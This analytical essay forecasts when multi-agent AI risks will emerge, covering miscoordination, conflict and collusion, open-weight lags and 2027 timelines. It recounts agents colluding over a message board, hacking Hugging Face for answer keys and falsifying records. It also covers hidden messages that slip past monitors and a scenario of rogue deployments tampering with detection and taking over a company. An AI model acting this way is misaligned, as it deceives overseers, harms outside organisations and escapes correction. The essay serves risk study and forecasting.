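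The message board also surprised her. Before the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had launched several sub-agents. She thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face for answer keys, and that reports of them "leaving notes" for each other might be a garbled account of something ordinary. She also hadn't expected them to risk their own tasks so readily for others, or to put so much effort into falsifying their records.

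Cotra's second surprise is better evidence that outsiders can infer little from a company's first statement than that AI keeps arriving early. She was wrong about something that had already happened, because OpenAI had disclosed little at that point. Her January forecasts covered time horizons, revenue and the automation of research, but not separate agents organising themselves, so she had not predicted a date for that.

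### Do these errors carry over to coordination?

Cotra's March essay makes the best argument that a surprise about time horizons should also change forecasts about teams of agents. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project splits fairly easily, and a project that takes years almost has to be split. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the pieces. Anyone who underestimated time horizons would then have underestimated teams too. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But agents are cheap to run and patient, and can keep far more detailed records than people would.

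The tests of successive models only partly support the argument. Mythos 5 was the best at pooling scattered facts, but in the sepsis test, the strongest model lost the most by working in a team.

The kind of coordination being forecast probably matters. Teams of agents that solve problems a program can check resemble the benchmarks on which forecasters have tended to underestimate progress. Agents from different companies doing business with one another resemble the economic measures, where forecasters have sometimes expected too much because companies have to adopt the technology first. Collusion depends on what agents are inclined to do and on what their developers reward, so an error in forecasting mathematics scores is almost no evidence about it.

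A forecaster could reasonably raise her starting probability of fast emergence a little for the first kind, but she should avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she has already adjusted her forecast because the 2026 models were stronger than expected, it already partly accounts for their better scores on teamwork.

### Few people wrote forecasts down

Scoring forecasts about coordination directly would be better, but very few exist. Researchers predicted this type of event but not when it would happen. Anderson writes that "none of this was unanticipated", and cites Hammond and colleagues' 2025 warning that groups of agents could collude to gain dangerous abilities that no member has. *AI 2027* describes collectives of AI copies acting together, but so far it has been graded on measures such as benchmarks and revenue.

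When Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in early 2026, someone asked on a forum whether anyone had predicted it, preferably with numbers. People replying in *Predictions of moltbook, crustafarians, and SOUL.md* pointed to academic papers and a 2001 science fiction story. The lack of a written prediction that matched Moltbook surprised one person, even though Moltbook itself had not.

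The AI company Opper has published language models' answers about when a large group of a leading laboratory's agents would hack an innocent organisation to cheat on benchmarks. MiniMax M3's answer was 2028. The question resembles the July incident so closely that someone probably wrote it afterwards, but the answer was based on the state of AI in 2024 and 2025. It therefore gives a rough idea of how far off such an event seemed then, though it is only one answer from one model.

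The closest thing to a market forecast is Manifold's *Will a multi-agent AI system publicly outperform a solo frontier model*, which has a deadline of July 2026. It had three traders and stood at 89%. It would resolve "yes" on any documented result in which two or more collaborating agents beat the best single model on a recognised benchmark. One trader, apparently a bot, cited a Microsoft system of more than 100 agents that scored 88.45% on a security benchmark, compared with 83.1% for Anthropic's Mythos alone. The trader added that a rule requiring equal computing budgets would change its forecast. Without that rule, a "yes" would show only that a group of agents beat a single model, possibly by using more computing power.

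The shortage may soon ease, because *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Markets cover a few popular topics, but an AI forecaster will answer a question that interests only a handful of people, as long as somebody writes the question properly.

### Two questions that could be settled

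The answer to "Will AI agents learn to coordinate by the end of 2027?" was already open to dispute in November 2026. An optimist could have answered yes, because four small models sorted numbers together 93% of the time and hundreds of agents had organised an attack. A sceptic could have replied that, in the maze, eight agents that talked did no better than eight that didn't, and that teams of coders missed sepsis cases that a single agent caught.

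Adding the word "emergent" to a forecasting question wouldn't help. *TeamGym* (2026), which describes a training environment for team decisions, uses "emergent coordination" to mean systematic changes in who takes part, who speaks next and what they communicate, provided the designers didn't reward those changes separately. That definition is reasonable for research, but it would make a forecasting question far too easy to satisfy, because a team could meet it without solving any more problems.

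Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows the alternative. It takes a company's loosely worded forecast and defines the outcome closely enough for events to prove it wrong. A similar treatment of teamwork might begin with this question:

> By 31 December 2027, will a team of eight agents trained together solve at least 10 percentage points more long software tasks than eight separate agents with a matched budget?

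Both sides would start from the same model and get the same number of training attempts and updates. The test would have at least 200 tasks, each taking a skilled person eight hours or more. A side would succeed on a task if any of its agents solved it. Nobody could give the agents a plan.

The rules also have to specify each agent's allowance of text and actions, because "matched budget" can mean two things. In the puzzle games that Park and colleagues studied, teams beat separate agents when every agent had a full allowance, but lost to a single agent when the whole team shared one agent's allowance. For the software question, each of the eight agents should get a single agent's normal allowance.

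With 200 tasks per side and success rates near 50%, luck alone would produce a gap of about ten points or more roughly one time in 20, so a threshold below ten points would need more tasks. In the maze, four agents that could talk led four separate agents by 9.4 points, which would have narrowly missed a ten-point threshold.

Publication bias is harder to deal with. If any published test could settle the question, laboratories whose teams lost might not publish their results. Only tests whose plans were published in advance should therefore count, and the first to qualify should decide the answer. If nobody runs one, the question should be void, because a "no" would mean only that nobody had run a qualifying test.

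A second question could cover coordination that nobody asked for:

> In tests run during 2027, will agents with separate tasks and no instruction to communicate solve at least 10 percentage points more of their tasks when they can read one another's notes?

All the agents would run on one laboratory's model with the same allowance, and could leave files in a shared workspace. Each group would have at least 200 tasks. In the comparison group, software would hide other agents' files. The same rules on advance plans and void questions would apply. Solutions obtained by cheating would count, because the question is about coordination rather than honesty. A "no" wouldn't prove that the agents had ignored one another, since they could talk at length and still mislead each other, as the July agents did about the grader. The evaluators should therefore also publish how often an agent acted on another's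 note.

The tests would have to take place in 2027, but reports published up to 30 June 2028 should count. The extra six months allow for delays in reporting, which would have been easy to overlook in 2026. A question closing on 30 June 2026 on whether a laboratory's agents would coordinate without permission would have resolved "no", even though OpenAI's agents had started doing so seven weeks earlier.

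## What the trends suggest about the timing of multi-agent risks

Some harms come from agents coordinating badly and others from agents coordinating well, so we could not predict when agents will cause harm just from knowing when they will work well together. Hammond and colleagues divide these failures into three types, according to whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

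In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to act together to reach it, like the American-trained and Indian-trained drivers that blocked an ambulance. The goal has to be exactly the same. Two agents that each want to win a prize don't share a goal if only one can win it.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Wars and overfished lakes are both examples. An everyday example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If every assistant did this, restaurants would be fully booked but half empty, even though no assistant had harm as its goal.

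The third type, collusion, is cooperation that people don't want.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' goals, because more capable agents may be better at achieving those goals. On this view, miscoordination should be worst early on, while conflict and collusion should get worse later. Tests of newer models only partly fit this pattern. Mythos 5 pooled facts far better than other models, but newer models still tended to make identical choices.

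### Which conditions held by December 2026

Five conditions affect how likely and how harmful these failures are: capable agents, a way for them to affect one another, a motive, many agents in contact, and weak oversight.

| Condition | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agents | Yes: teams write large programs and proofs | Yes: agents locked rivals out of machines in tests | Yes: agents broke into Hugging Face |
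| A channel | Not needed, and a poor one makes things worse | Yes: shared machines, budgets and calendars | Yes: message boards and public prices |
| A motive | Not needed | Yes, wherever users want different things | Yes: impossible tasks, higher profits |
| Many agents in contact | Yes, inside companies | Partly: contact between companies is just beginning | Yes inside laboratories, partly in markets |
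| Weak oversight | Depends on how closely people check the work | Likely where no company controls all the agents | Yes in the July tests, unclear elsewhere |

Miscoordination requires the least capability from agents of any multi-agent risk, and it is already common. So far it has mostly wasted effort, as in the unplayable games that Anthropic's agent teams built. Its worst effects will come when people rely on groups of agents for work where a failure hurts someone, and the timing of that depends more on adoption than on progress in AI. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to last longest where agents have no time to communicate, as in traffic.

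The evidence for conflict comes mainly from tests. In one benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In another study, models played the leaders of eight countries, and all five models tested escalated in some form, even when they had peaceful options. Both studies date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models. Mythos 5, for example, nearly always ended its fights in a truce.

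The main missing condition for conflict is contact between agents that work for different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, describes three kinds of deployment. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations agree on rules for a shared system, such as a marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. Many organisations already use agents internally, but contact with other organisations' agents is only starting. As that contact grows, each organisation becomes less able to prevent failures on its own. Two of the conditions for conflict, contact and weak oversight, are therefore likely to arrive together.

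All five conditions for collusion held at OpenAI in July 2026, but oversight was unusually weak. Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off monitoring systems for those tests and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The incident is therefore better evidence of what can happen without monitoring than of what happens in ordinary use, although the agents that posted on the German wiki had ordinary search tasks.

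Ordinary monitoring may not be enough. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, one model tried to hide a message in innocent-looking text for another model to decode, while an equally capable model watched. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%. None of them had been trained to hide messages. A monitor that reads one agent at a time can also miss harm that is spread across several. Anderson gives the example of a hacking group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. The group had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and give them to other Claude agents. Newer models also solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers see less of why agents act as they do.

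### What each trend can date

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an agent can complete, help estimate when the first condition will be met. An agent that loses track of its task after an hour can't run a long campaign or organise other agents for days. But the measure describes agents working alone, and the July agents handed work on when they were running out of budget. A group that keeps good notes can pursue a project longer than any of its members could, so a dangerous group project may become possible before any single agent's time horizon is long enough to complete it.

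The **Epoch Capabilities Index** combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The acceleration started before November. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of progress and checked which best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

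We can use the index to estimate when agents reach a given level of general ability, but the sepsis test showed that we can't use it to predict what a team will do with that ability. We also know of no score at which agents become able to collude or manage a large project.

Anthropic's largest game-building teams had 80 agents, its second Fermat team had 1,000, and OpenAI ran about 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. These numbers describe different jobs at different companies, and each mostly reflects how much the company was willing to spend, so they don't establish a trend.

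Computing power is a better guide to how many agents a company could run. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If a laboratory's total computing capacity grew that fast and each agent needed the same amount as before, a laboratory that could run 10,000 agents this year could run 25,000 next year. This projection helps estimate when one company's agents will interact with each other, but it is of very little use for predicting when agents from different companies will, because that depends on contracts, standards and trust.

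**The cost of joint training.** The cheapest version of Burtenshaw and Rasul's sorting experiment cost about $50 for 7,500 team attempts. At the same price per attempt, Jha and colleagues' 51,200 attempts would cost about $340, and probably less, because their teams wrote much less by the end. So cost is not an obstacle to training small teams on simple tasks. No comparable figure is known for a leading laboratory, where one attempt might last hours. A single price for a toy task also isn't a trend, so we can't use it to predict when more expensive joint training will arrive.

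### When downloadable models could do the same

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run and retrain the model, and the developer can't monitor it or take it back. The time these open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long laboratories can keep a dangerous skill under their supervision.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's general benchmark score and counts back to the day a public closed model first reached it. Epoch AI compares scores on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can do. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also published by Epoch AI, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* give estimates for cybersecurity.

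| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open model, Amazon Ergo, on 3 December | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

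The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days.

Mozilla also finds that the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models currently handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, so open models would overtake them in about 11 months if both trends continued. That seems unlikely, since Mozilla observes that the gap reopens with each round of releases.

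Where the lag falls in AISI's range depends on the kind of task. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months. On longer exercises, it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of about seven months. Organising a team over several days is more like the longer exercises, so the longer lag seems the better estimate for it.

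Public models may themselves be behind what laboratories have inside. Raschka makes this point about his own figures. If g is the number of months between a skill's first appearance inside a laboratory and its appearance in a public closed model, and L is the open-weight lag, then

date in downloadable models = date inside the laboratory + g + L

Suppose a laboratory's internal model first becomes able to reliably organise hundreds of agents in January 2027. The table uses a lag of three months for general benchmarks and six to seven months for cybersecurity.

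| Gap before public release (g) | Public closed model | Downloadable, general lag | Downloadable, cybersecurity lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2027 | April 2027 | July or August 2027 |
| 3 months | April 2027 | July 2027 | October or November 2027 |
| 6 months | July 2027 | October 2027 | January or February 2028 |

Nobody outside the laboratories knows g, and it may differ between skills. Some agents in the July attack ran on a model that was already public, so g may have been close to zero for at least one skill, joining in with other agents' misbehaviour.

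The lag for coordination could also be quite different from the lag on benchmarks, and possibly shorter, because coordination depends on how a model was trained as well as on how capable it is. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has already trained an orchestrator. The sorting teams ran on a small downloadable model, so there was no lag for that skill. Anyone with a suitable task can train an open model to work in a team without waiting for its developer to do so.

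It could also be longer, because downloading a model doesn't provide the computing power to run a thousand copies of it, and the largest teams relied on software that engineers had built for them.

Collusion is even harder to date this way because it depends on inclination as well as skill. If OpenAI is right that sub-agent training taught its agents to contact one another, an open model would pick up the habit when its developer adopted similar training, whatever its benchmark scores. That might never happen, or it might already have happened. An open model that did collude would also be harder to stop because, as Anderson points out, such models rely on their own refusals as a safeguard, with no company monitoring how people use them.

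Theft could remove the lag. Lifland and colleagues think that if a laboratory soon trains an AI that surpasses human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and might get the weights too.

### The case for 2027

The most definite dates come from that same update, which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November. All of the forecasters now think that, barring a deliberate slowdown, the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the forecaster with the shortest timeline, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

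Several methods gave roughly similar dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and extending the speed-up that its employees report gave mid-2028. The project's model, matched to the speed-up that the forecasters inferred from METR's report, gave February 2027 or somewhat later.

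The largest influence on the forecasters was METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR guesses AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

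Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods, and in her account AI is speeding up only the methods. These must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is unchanged, then

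speed of improvement in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

To improve methods two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because each discovery is harder than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. If better AI keeps speeding up AI research, then by simple extrapolation superintelligence would arrive within a year.

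This matters for teams of agents, although none of it is a forecast about them. A laboratory that automates its research would have many agents working together on its most sensitive systems, with fewer people able to follow what they do. Slow detection also matters more when progress is faster. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for about eight weeks, starting on 12 May, before the July message board began. If progress has doubled in speed, models improve as much in eight weeks as they used to in sixteen.

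### What rogue agents could soon do

Cotra had made a more specific forecast in August, after she investigated the July attack. She expected frontier agents to be able to set up a rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without the company's knowledge.

Cotra then described how the group could grow. The agents could tamper with the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gradually take control of the company and of the models it builds next. By then, governments and armies might depend on those models too. Her six-month estimate covered only whether agents would be capable of the first step, not whether they would take it. She thought they might also gain the motive if their scale, cooperation,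 ambition and deceptiveness made another jump as large as the one from earlier cheating to the July attack.

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives no dates but expects laboratories to use more, and more complex, multi-agent training because they want agents that can do larger jobs. He also argues that groups of rogue agents will become more ambitious, because agents look for help when they are stuck, and as models improve, only ambitious goals will leave them stuck. He adds that any clean-up that misses some groups will leave behind the most persistent and best hidden ones. The July incident partly supports him. The agents mostly sought help when stuck, and they resumed messaging after OpenAI erased their earlier messages, but they never aimed at anything more ambitious than passing their tests.

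Anthropic's August study sounds much calmer, judging that true multi-agent systems are in their infancy. The bad games and identical choices in its tests were good reasons for that judgement. The second Fermat proof came later and makes the judgement look somewhat dated for work that a program can check. But the proof doesn't refute it, because engineers had supplied much of the structure of the team that produced the proof.

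### Where the views conflict

Anthropic's judgement and Cotra's August forecast are compatible. Anthropic was mostly describing how well agents work together on jobs that people give them, while Cotra was describing what agents could do against a company's wishes. The July agents were often bad at teamwork but still good enough at it to break into another company, so failed team projects are not good evidence that the risk of collusion is low.

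The AI Futures Project's dates are for another event, the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher. That could happen without any collusion if a company automated its research with agents that it kept carefully apart. Collusion can also come first, as it did in 2026. Slower progress in research would therefore be only a weak reason to expect collusion to come later.

The rate of AI improvement is disputed. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to extrapolate, which would remove most of the case for shorter timelines.

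Outsiders can do little to settle this from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted version. Her November essay and the AI Futures Project's update both rely heavily on this one assessment of one company, so their agreement supports 2027 much less than agreement between two separate investigations would. The clearest public check will be whether other developers' scores on the Epoch index also rise above their old trend during 2027.

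Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models improve, but Anthropic doubts that greater intelligence will fix it. If Hammond and colleagues are right, a company with unreliable agent teams could wait for the next model. If Anthropic is right, the failures will last until somebody trains or organises agents specifically to avoid them, and they will do more damage as people give teams more important work.

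These forecasts all leave out conflict and price-fixing between agents from different companies. More capable models make both more feasible, but both also require contact between those agents, which is still missing and which none of the five trends measures. The number of purchases or contracts that agents negotiate with other companies' agents would be a much better guide to the timing of these risks, especially alongside the share of those deals that a person approves.
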